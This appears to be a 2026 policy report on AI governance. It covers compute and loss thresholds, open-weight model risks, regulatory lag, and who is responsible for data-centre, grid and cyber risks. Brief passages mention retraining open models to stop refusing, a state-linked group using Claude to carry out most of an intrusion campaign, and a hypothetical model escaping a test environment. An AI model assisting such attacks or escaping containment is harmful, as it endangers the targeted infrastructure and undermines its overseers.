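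Efficiency gains may depend on compute, because researchers test ideas by training models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that extra research labour from AI has roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of compute holding it back, but thinks such a shortage could still appear later. AI labour also runs on chips, and in October Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month. Limits on computing power could therefore slow the search for efficiency, but would not affect methods already published.

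### Gains after pretraining

Pretraining loss does not capture a large part of recent progress. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica reports scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. According to Epoch AI, models trained to reason at length have gained about 14 points a year on the index, so the 22-point gap represents more than a year and a half of progress.

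At first, this route took little extra compute. According to Epoch AI, most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training, so a developer could increase later training tenfold and add only 9% to the total. GPT-5 even took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that extra effort after pretraining brought better returns. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

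Users can also get more from a finished model by using more compute for inference. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 400 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 500-token answer. If it works as an agent and writes ten million tokens, it uses 8 × 10¹⁸, or 20,000 times as many.

Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three, at about the time developers increased inference and reinforcement learning. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such restrictive conditions. The two increases came too close together for anyone to separate their effects, but the exception fits the idea that a model's abilities depend partly on how much computation its user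 can pay for. A threshold based on training compute does not count the computation used to run the model.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on text written by a larger one, further reduces the computing power needed for training. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens, which takes 8 × 10²³ operations. Training a model of 20 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 1.2 × 10²³, so the total is less than 1% of 10²⁶. The small model won't match the large one at everything, but it may come close in a narrow skill such as finding software flaws. A company that runs the large model on its own servers can limit how much text one customer takes from it, but if the model is published, anyone can run it for as long as they like.

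### The fall in OpenAI's loss

Pachocki's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The acceleration is striking because loss would normally fall more slowly over time, as each tenfold increase in compute removes a share of what is left.

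There is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but the size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR puts it at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The test sample is also small, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens.

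The curve does not separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods or data. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the combined result of two years of research.

The losses support this reading. Mowshowitz notes that they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to late 2026, loss fell from about 0.91 to about 0.76, or roughly 0.04 a year on average. That is about twice the rate METR calculated for the years before 2026, not seven times. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier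 years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

Overall capability did not jump in the same way either. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in trend at that time. On 5 December three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely moves. This would explain why capability rose steadily while OpenAI's loss was flat.

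### Limits on loss instead of compute

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds better pretraining methods, even if the training run is no larger.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would give developers a reason to use more reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica notes, creates its own problems in controlling models.

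Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a limit on pretraining loss would miss. It used pretraining loss and release date to predict the capability scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best downloadable models. If the leading closed models behave the same way, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

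Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer neatly, especially if developers had no other way to improve their models and put all their effort into this one. A developer could also cheat a limit on loss with a model that never wrote the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Where developers cooperate, a limit on loss would work better than a limit on compute, but it would need to be combined with capability tests.

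### Who uses AI compute

World totals are a particularly poor guide to risk from frontier models, because frontier developers use only a minority of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates from company information and chip sales that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had around 20–30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably over a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20 million, of which 12 to 16 million were in operation, assuming installation takes three to six months.

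Google and Meta are harder to assess because they also use their chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, serving cloud customers. Together they owned about a third of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI guesses that their frontier laboratories used roughly half of that, or about 15% of the world total. On that estimate, the five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute.

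The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity OpenAI disclosed and converts it into chips, using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. This gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it rests mainly on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor. Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity according to the memo, but 42% of its cloud spending according to press reports. Anthropic's growth late in the year and its cheaper chips may explain some of the difference.

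Frontier developers' minority share of compute may also not last. If two developers together held 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their compute each year while the total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Total compute would then be a better indicator of frontier activity than it is today. For now, a regulator looking for dangerous models learns more from who rents a cluster than from the number of clusters.

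### Open models and cyberattacks

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't cut off an abusive user's access, and a skilled user can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Open-weight models are only six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability, so a closed model's safeguards may give defenders little more than half a year before people can get similar help from a model without those safeguards.

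Attackers already use such models. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

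Epoch AI and the research company Ipsos polled US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. Epoch AI used the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as its starting point, so the result is some evidence that releasing a more capable model doesn't quickly lead to more victims among the public.

The two findings can both be true. The second poll took place in the month when the rise reported by the British centre began. Many attacks hit companies and public bodies, whose customers may not find out for months. Polls also miss modest changes. If the share of people reporting an incident rose from 10% in June to 12% in September, there would be a fifth more victims, but the rise would be too small to tell apart from chance in two polls of 1,000 people each. The British report is better evidence of what attackers are doing,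 though the polls better show how little of it ordinary Americans had felt by September.

Neither finding shows that the harm depended on the size of a training run. The British attackers needed cheap, easily obtained models, and they succeeded mostly against poorly protected targets. For attacks like these, better security and faster action against resold accounts would probably prevent more harm than a limit on training. Compute still matters to an attacker who wants to run hundreds of agents at once, though, and a cloud provider could notice such a customer.

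### Data that would settle the question

For each model, developers could publish the compute they used before and after pretraining, the model's loss on a shared set of texts, and its capability scores at several fixed amounts of inference. Researchers could then estimate how much each kind of compute contributes. Ivanov could do part of this for open-weight models because anyone can measure their loss, but outsiders can't measure the loss of closed models. Repeating Patel and Han's experiment at a thousand or more times the scale would show whether efficiency improves as fast for large models as for small ones.

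To track harm, cybersecurity agencies could record which model an attacker used, whether the attacker had downloaded it or rented access, and whether the attack would have failed without it. Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the timing of attacks can help identify their cause. If a new kind of attack becomes more common soon after a closed model gains the relevant ability, that model's safeguards are failing, but if the rise comes six months later, when an open-weight model catches up, wider access is the more likely cause.

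Companies already have some of the best evidence but keep it secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its October assessment, because the company believed this evidence could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A regulator with the power to demand the missing material could start with that table.

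## Can rules be made as fast as data centres are built?

A good rule achieves much less if companies finish building before it takes effect. Companies can build a gigawatt data centre in two years or less, according to Epoch AI (2025), while US grid regulators took more than two years to file their first standards for such sites. How much that delay matters depends on how fast the danger grows and on what regulators learn by waiting.

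### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to decide what to change. By the time the harms are clear, companies have invested in the technology and customers depend on it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by then "control has become costly and slow".

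The dilemma is milder for some risks than for others. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that a new technology may do harm in a familiar way. Exhaust from a gas turbine causes the same illnesses whether the turbine powers a steelworks or a data centre, so regulators can limit the exhaust without understanding AI. Parson expects more trouble with risks that cause harm in newly discovered ways, and with technologies so broad that they are hard to define, such as AI. The loss of demand in Virginia in July 2024 falls between these cases, because engineers understood voltage dips well but not how data centres' backup systems would respond to several in a row.

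Regulators have often acted late and still succeeded. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers cut emissions. Parson adds that acting late works only if the damage is gradual and reversible. We can reasonably hope for that with most air pollution, but not with a dangerous model that anyone can download.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. AI companies are doing the opposite by concentrating their computers on huge campuses. But small units alone would not be enough. In Virginia, the demand came from many separate buildings, which disconnected from the grid together because their equipment reacted in similar ways.

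### The pacing problem and the case for waiting

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, studies what he calls the pacing problem, in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance" (ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018)). In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he gives the example of nanotechnology. Some experts had insisted 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern it, but the United States still had no law specific to it.

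Marchant's answer is soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and standards that nobody can enforce directly. These can work if someone else has power over the people they apply to. Leading journals, for instance, refuse to publish stem-cell research that breaks agreed standards. But Marchant and a colleague examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that their commitments were met.

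Other legal scholars think haste is the greater danger. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that a bad statute tends to survive because businesses adapt to it and people build careers on compliance. California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard before people understood the harm to health from the flame retardants that manufacturers used to meet it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) adds that US agencies now face so many procedural steps that they often issue informal guidance instead of updating their rules.

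AEI's *The Value of Waiting* compares a regulator's freedom to wait with a financial option, which is worth more when the future is uncertain. The comparison also implies that delay is worthwhile only while the expected value of new information exceeds the harm done in the meantime. A ride-through rule written in August 2024 might have missed the data centres' practice of counting voltage dips, which NERC described in January 2025, so those six months of waiting were worthwhile. The case for waiting weakened after that, because regulators knew the main cause and companies kept building.

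Dickinson and Frazier would leave most problems to the courts, which adapt old principles to new facts. That would not have helped with the 2024 disturbance in Virginia, because it was a warning rather than an accident and left no obvious victim to bring a case.

### Calculating the lag

Governance lag is the time between the first clear sign of a risk and an enforceable rule against it. If something doubles every D months, it doubles L/D times during a lag of L months, so it grows by a factor of

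2^(L/D).

Proposed grid rules were filed in November 2026, 28 months after the disturbance of July 2024. By Epoch AI's figures, record power capacity at a single site doubles every ten months. At that rate, the capacity of the largest site grew roughly sevenfold (2^(28/10) ≈ 7) before any standard was enforceable.

Most of that time passed before NERC had a deadline. According to Troutman Energy Report, NERC committed on 20 March 2026, 20 months after the disturbance, to filing by the end of that year. The record for power at a single site quadrupled in those 20 months and grew about 1.7-fold in the eight months between the commitment and the filing. NERC was investigating and issuing advice during the first 20 months, so it could not have eliminated that period entirely. But an earlier deadline would probably have saved more time than faster drafting.

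The last months of a lag also add the most danger. If the danger at any moment is proportional to capacity, finishing ten months sooner would have avoided 58% of the total exposure over the 28 months.

The sevenfold figure depends heavily on the measure used, as the table shows. The Virginia row uses the 1,500 megawatts lost in July 2024 and the net 3,800 megawatts lost in July 2026.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in 28 months |
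|---|---|---|
| Demand lost in the Virginia disturbances | About 18 months | 2.9-fold |
| Record power capacity of one site | 10 months | 7-fold |
| AI computing capacity sold per quarter, worldwide | 9 months | 8.6-fold |
| Record computing capacity of one site | 7 months | 16-fold |

The Virginia figure is the closest to the danger itself, but two events cannot establish a trend. The 16-fold figure is the least relevant to the grid because it includes gains in chip efficiency. Record site power is a compromise, as it covers only the largest site and measures how much power that site could draw rather than its actual use. The estimates for individual sites are also rough. If those for the record sites of 2024 and 2026 were each off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true growth could be anywhere from about 3.5-fold to 14-fold.

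The result also depends on the dates chosen. Counting from NERC's January 2025 report shortens the lag to 22 months and reduces the growth to 4.6-fold. Counting until a rule applies, rather than until it is filed, increases both. If FERC approves PJM's proposal, it will apply to new sites in January 2027, after 30 months and eightfold growth, and to existing sites a year later. The formula gives 18-fold growth by January 2028, which is probably too high because the record would have to grow about 2.6-fold from November 2026. Epoch AI projects that the largest planned site it tracks will have only about twice the power of the current record holder, and not until the second quarter of 2028.

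Harm does not necessarily grow as fast as capacity. A data-centre owner can sometimes fix a dangerous UPS setting in an existing building, so a late rule may still remove much of the risk. A delay is more worrying where owners would have to replace equipment or where the harm is permanent.

### How long other rules took

The table gives the time from each law's formal proposal to the date it first applied. It leaves out the time lawmakers took to notice the problem, so the figures understate the full lag.

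| Law | Proposed | Applied | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 |
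| EU duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 |

The EU started regulating AI early, but legislators did not foresee the general-purpose models that now worry them most. The Commission's 2021 proposal, written before ChatGPT existed, sorted AI systems by how people would use them. The Council and Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is still easy to control.

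The EU AI Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit and the control of electricity supplies. Developers were supposed to rely on technical standards to show that they complied, but the standards were not ready. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, therefore postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the stand-alone duties would have begun.

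The Omnibus shows that the EU can legislate in eight months when it faces a fixed date and the easiest solution is delay. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are largely cosmetic, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself more time. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 learned that a European deadline may move at the last minute, which gives them less reason to prepare early for the next one.

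California was quicker partly because it had already debated a stricter bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. The process took 23 months, from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 until SB 53 took effect in January 2026. California also did not have to wait for technical standards, because SB 53 relies on disclosure and lets developers write their own safety frameworks.

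China moved fastest because its regulators could issue the measures without a vote in the legislature. They still softened the draft after public comment, including its requirements for accurate training data. The comparison suggests that a government can act within months if it asks for little or faces little opposition. Agreeing quickly on demanding technical duties is much harder when several independent lawmakers are involved.

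### Rules triggered by measured events

Legislators can save time by deciding in advance what will happen if a measurement passes a set limit. The US Clean Air Act does this for ozone. If an area fails to meet the federal limit by its deadline, the law moves it into a category with stricter requirements, without another vote in Congress. Ozone levels have fallen by roughly a fifth since 1990, although national rules for cars and power plants also contributed.

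A regulatory trigger works only if it measures the right thing, as US banking law shows. Since 1991, the law has required regulators to intervene in stages as a bank's capital falls below set levels. But Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it collapsed in March 2023, because the measure of capital largely excluded its losses on long-term bonds.

FERC and PJM acted after measured disturbances, but nobody had set a trigger for action beforehand. If a standing rule had given grid operators 12 months to propose ride-through requirements after any loss of more than 1,000 megawatts of computing demand, their deadline would have been July 2025. By then, the power of the largest site had grown 2.3-fold instead of sevenfold. Operators would also have had six months to use NERC's findings about the cause.

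Event triggers work for the power grid because a disturbance can reveal a weakness without causing a blackout. They work for catastrophic AI risks only if regulators also treat near misses as triggers, such as a model breaking out of a test environment.

### Thresholds that agencies can change

The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10²⁵ compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission would use a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is much quicker than passing a new law.

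US export controls on computers have used adjustable thresholds before, with mixed results. Presidents raised the limit several times as ordinary machines became faster. In early 2002, for example, it went from 85,000 to 190,000 million theoretical operations a second. But in 1997 Congress had required a 180-day wait before some increases could take effect. When Apple released its Power Mac G4 in 1999, that desktop computer fell under controls meant for supercomputers, even though President Clinton had already announced a higher limit.

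The Commission faces a harder choice than those presidents did, because AI progress gives it reasons both to raise and to lower its threshold. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown at least fourfold a year. To cover only the same leading group of developers as in August 2024, the Commission would have had to raise the threshold about 25-fold by December 2026, to 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. But if training efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in August 2024 now takes about 8 × 10²³. To cover every model with that capability, the Commission would have had to lower the threshold by a factor of 13.

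A regulator that can change a threshold quickly must still decide which of these aims to pursue. Dickinson and Frazier object that compute thresholds soon cover many more models than legislators intended, which is an argument for raising them. A regulator worried about the spread of dangerous abilities would want to lower them. The Commission could make its decisions more predictable by publishing the threshold's aim and the evidence that would lead it to change the threshold.

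### Temporary rules

A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless legislators renew it. Dickinson and Frazier favour these clauses because a rule's supporters then have to show that it works. The approach worked in 2015, when the legal provision behind the US government's bulk collection of telephone records was due to expire. Congress had to act and replaced the programme with a narrower one.

A sunset clause can also end a rule that nearly everyone wants to keep. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend security standards for chemical plants, but the Senate did not pass the bill before the programme expired three days later. The government lost its authority to enforce security plans at about 3,200 high-risk sites. An unrelated dispute could cause a similar lapse and leave data centres or model weights unprotected. Legislators could reduce this danger by letting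 the agency extend a rule once, for a year, if they missed the renewal date.

Dickinson and Frazier also propose sunrise clauses, which delay a duty until regulators have the staff, measurements or tests to enforce it. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal similarly tied the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, with final dates in case the standards never came. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which give companies more certainty and leave industry experts who help write the standards with less to gain from delay.

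### Technical standards

Standards can shorten the process because specialists can revise them without reopening the law. In 2005 FERC required large wind farms to stay connected through brief voltage dips, and manufacturers built that ability into their turbines. In its July 2026 order on computational loads, FERC took the same approach in stages. According to Troutman Energy Report, it told NERC to start with measures that would soon reduce known risks and to refine them with experience.

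The EU fared much worse. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the rest were still in development.

One reason for the difference is that engineers can specify how deep a voltage dip a machine must withstand, while experts still disagree about how to test an AI system for fairness or reliability. The other is that a deadline has little force if missing it brings more time. The AI Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if the standards bodies are late, but the Commission instead asked legislators to postpone the duties.

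### Licences reviewed at each expansion

A regulator can also review a site whenever its owner wants to enlarge it. Operators of US nuclear plants need permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before they raise power output, and they need a new safety analysis to go beyond what the original one covered. The commission has approved more than 150 increases.

The Clean Air Act shows how such reviews can fail. It required old power plants to install modern pollution controls only when their owners made major changes, which gave owners a reason to keep old plants instead of replacing them. Owners described large overhauls as routine maintenance and kept plants running without the controls. The government sued seven electricity companies over this in 1999.

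Data centres also grow faster than nuclear plants. Colossus 1 went from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 200,000 in five and a half months, according to Epoch AI. PJM has proposed a joint review of data centres and power plants that would take a year, Howland reports. If every doubling needed a year-long review, the review would become the main limit on growth. That would be an arbitrary way to choose a pace, though supporters of a slowdown might welcome it. A regulator could instead study the full planned size at the start and approve it in stages, with a short test of the equipment before each stage opened.

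### Testing whether faster rules are better

A rule made quickly may be badly designed. Dickinson and Frazier want laws to specify in advance who will review them, which measures the reviewers will use and which findings will lead to changes. For grid rules, the most useful measure would be the share of computing demand that disconnects during a fault of a given depth and duration. In July 2026, a fault disconnected about 60% of the affected clusters' peak demand. If a ride-through rule works, a similar fault should disconnect much less.

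PJM's proposed dates would allow a fairly good test of the rule. For most of 2027, new sites would have to comply while existing ones still had time to adapt, so engineers could compare how the two groups reacted to the same fault. New sites may also have better equipment for reasons unrelated to the rule, so engineers should also compare recordings from sites just above and just below the 50-megawatt limit.

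Regulators would also need to publish what compliance cost and how often they had to correct the rule. A standard that took one year to write and needed two quick amendments might still be better than one that took four years and needed none, if owners could make the changes cheaply. It would be worse if the first version required equipment that the next version prohibited.

The best evidence on developers' duties would be safety problems that came to light because of a rule. Regulators could count the dangerous abilities and incidents they learned about before the public did, and record how they responded. California and the EU began enforcing their laws seven months apart, so researchers could compare what each regulator learned about the same model. If officials learned nothing new from the reports California's law produced, its quick 12-month passage would be a poor model for other governments.

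## Who answers for risks that cross domains?

Most dangers of AI infrastructure already have a regulator. Grid regulators deal with voltage, environmental agencies with exhaust and labour inspectors with unsafe building sites. Responsibility is less clear when a failure in one field causes harm in another, because a regulator's powers usually cover only its own field. A banking supervisor can make a bank prepare for the loss of its cloud provider, but it can't make a power company reconnect that provider's data centre.

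### Who has power and who can only advise

The table lists the main bodies responsible for each risk. A body marked "advice only" cannot order a private company to act on that risk.

| Risk | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | California; New York from January 2027; CAISI (advice only) | AI Office | AI Security Institute (advice only) |
| Cybersecurity | Regulators of each industry; CISA (advice only for most private companies) | National cybersecurity authorities | Information Commissioner for cloud services; National Cyber Security Centre (advice only) |
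| Physical security | Police; CISA (advice only) | Police; national cybersecurity authorities | Police; National Protective Security Authority (advice only) |
| Electricity | FERC, NERC and state commissions | National energy regulators | Ofgem |
| Water and air | EPA and state agencies | National and local environmental agencies | Environmental agencies of the four nations |
| Worker safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration and state equivalents | National labour inspectorates | Health and Safety Executive |
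| Financial stability | Federal Reserve and other financial regulators | European Central Bank and financial supervisors; European Systemic Risk Board (advice only) | Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute test frontier models for dangerous abilities, but only with the developer's consent. If either found that a new model could disable a power station's controls, it could warn the developer and the government but could not stop the release. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, could begin a process that ends in an order to withdraw the model.

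The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to fix weaknesses in their computers, but it mostly advises private companies. A 2022 law will require companies in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. As of June 2026, the detailed reporting requirements were still to come.

That month President Trump divided the federal work on AI-enabled hacking among several agencies. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities, and the National Security Agency leads the classified testing of models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers can choose whether to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The work also depends on available funds under the White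 House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Gold Eagle, a coalition of these agencies and infrastructure companies, also relies on existing powers and resources, Verdict reports.

On 4 October, Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). The group coordinates federal policy and reports to the president and his chief of staff. When Trump announced it, he did not say what powers it would have (The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026)).

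The task force has persuaded six companies to agree to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Persuasion is much less useful in an emergency that involves hundreds of utilities, hospitals and banks.

### An attack on a large data centre

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry research body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lost its mobile app and contact centre (GB News' *Banking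 app outages hit customers*).

A site's owner is primarily responsible for protecting it. Fences, cameras and locked doors keep out intruders but do little against drones, and an attacker can shut down a data centre by destroying the cooling equipment outside it. US owners generally can't lawfully shoot down or jam drones, so they depend on the police and the armed forces for protection against attacks from the air. The US government also has no clear legal obligation to defend American-owned sites abroad.

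Insiders may be a more common threat than drones. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, cites industry surveys in which insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. Cloud services that handle federal data must meet physical security standards, but most operators of critical infrastructure are private companies that those standards don't cover.

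An attacker may be able to compromise a data center without entering the building. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* summarises ten weaknesses identified by the security firm Lava Labs. Reassigning AI chips from one customer to another can expose data if owners don't clear and isolate the machines properly. The fast links between chips often lack encryption. Remote-management systems can control thousands of machines at once, so an attacker with one stolen password could do damage across a whole cluster. Lava Labs ranks these weaknesses by severity but does not estimate how many sites have them.

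After an attack, the owner has to tell customers what happened. Amazon took nearly 36 hours from its first report of disruption to confirm the strikes, according to The Stack. EU law requires data-centre and cloud companies to give national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. The United States has no equivalent general duty to report physical attacks, and the American Security Project says that companies rarely report intrusions to the relevant agencies.

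Customers then need somewhere else to run their software. Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to keep running if another zone fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in its UAE region. If three zones share the work equally, each must normally run at no more than two-thirds of capacity for the region to handle the loss of one zone, and no more than one-third to handle the loss of two. Running at one-third leaves two-thirds of the equipment idle, which is expensive when chips are scarce.

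Amazon urged customers to move their work to other regions. As Simonovich and Beato point out in *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*, this may pass the problem back to the electricity grid. When data services switch between sites, an outage in one place can suddenly increase demand for power in another. Grid operators therefore need to know where the work will go, but the cloud provider decides that.

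Banks must plan for such failures, and their supervisors can check the plans. US hospitals must also have plans for emergencies and for restoring patient data, and cloud companies that store this data have legal duties to protect it. But these duties don't determine whose systems a cloud company should restore first, so a hospital could wait behind a shopping site with a better service contract.

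Under the US Telecommunications Service Priority programme, telephone companies must repair registered lines for users such as hospitals and emergency services before other lines. A similar rule for cloud services would be harder to run, because a hospital's records may depend on several software companies that share the same servers. Hospitals would have to identify those companies in advance.

An accident can expose the same gap. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon shut down 647 public systems, including postal banking. The fire began while workers were moving the batteries. A labour inspector can investigate how the workers moved them, but not why so many public services had no working backup.

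### An AI-assisted attack on a power company

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into the computer networks of about 30 organisations. Only a few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work. The company closed the group's accounts, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

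Other attackers have targeted power companies, which were not among the targets Anthropic described. On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar sites in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They damaged control equipment but did not cause a blackout. Polish investigators suspected that an AI model had written part of the destructive software used against a manufacturer in the same campaign. The table combines the two kinds of incident and follows an attack through US institutions.

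| Step | Who must act | Where the duty runs out |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses a model to find a way in | The developer, mainly under its own policies | Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy |
| The developer notices the misuse | The developer can warn the target and the government | No general federal law requires either warning |
| The attacker enters the power company's network | The power company, with help from CISA and the FBI | NERC's security standards miss many small local utilities |
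| Electricity fails | Grid operators, and the energy secretary in a declared emergency | Their powers protect the grid, not every service that uses it |
| A data centre's backup power runs out | The data centre's owner | No general federal rule sets a minimum supply of backup power |

The second step is the easiest to improve. A developer may see an attack before the victim does, but federal law lets the developer decide whether to warn anyone. The reporting duties in California and New York cover catastrophic incidents, so they would not apply to many intrusions. The Treasury's clearinghouse could pass a warning to the right power company within hours if it received one. A legal duty to report attempted attacks on critical services, with protection from lawsuits for honest mistakes, would make the clearinghouse much more useful.

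Small utilities are harder to protect because a small town can't afford a large security team. In 2023 the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon spent ten months inside the network of a municipal utility that distributes electricity and treats drinking water in Littleton, Massachusetts. There is no public evidence that AI played a part, but AI agents make it cheaper to search many small networks.

A company like Littleton's also connects two risks that separate federal agencies handle. Simonovich and Beato say that most data centres aim for at least 12 hours of backup power and water. If a combined utility lost control of both its power and water systems, generators could keep the computers running for a time, but many sites would struggle to cool them without water. The American Security Project says that many water systems supplying data-centre clusters have outdated controls and very few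 IT staff. No federal body is responsible for the connection between water systems and data centres.

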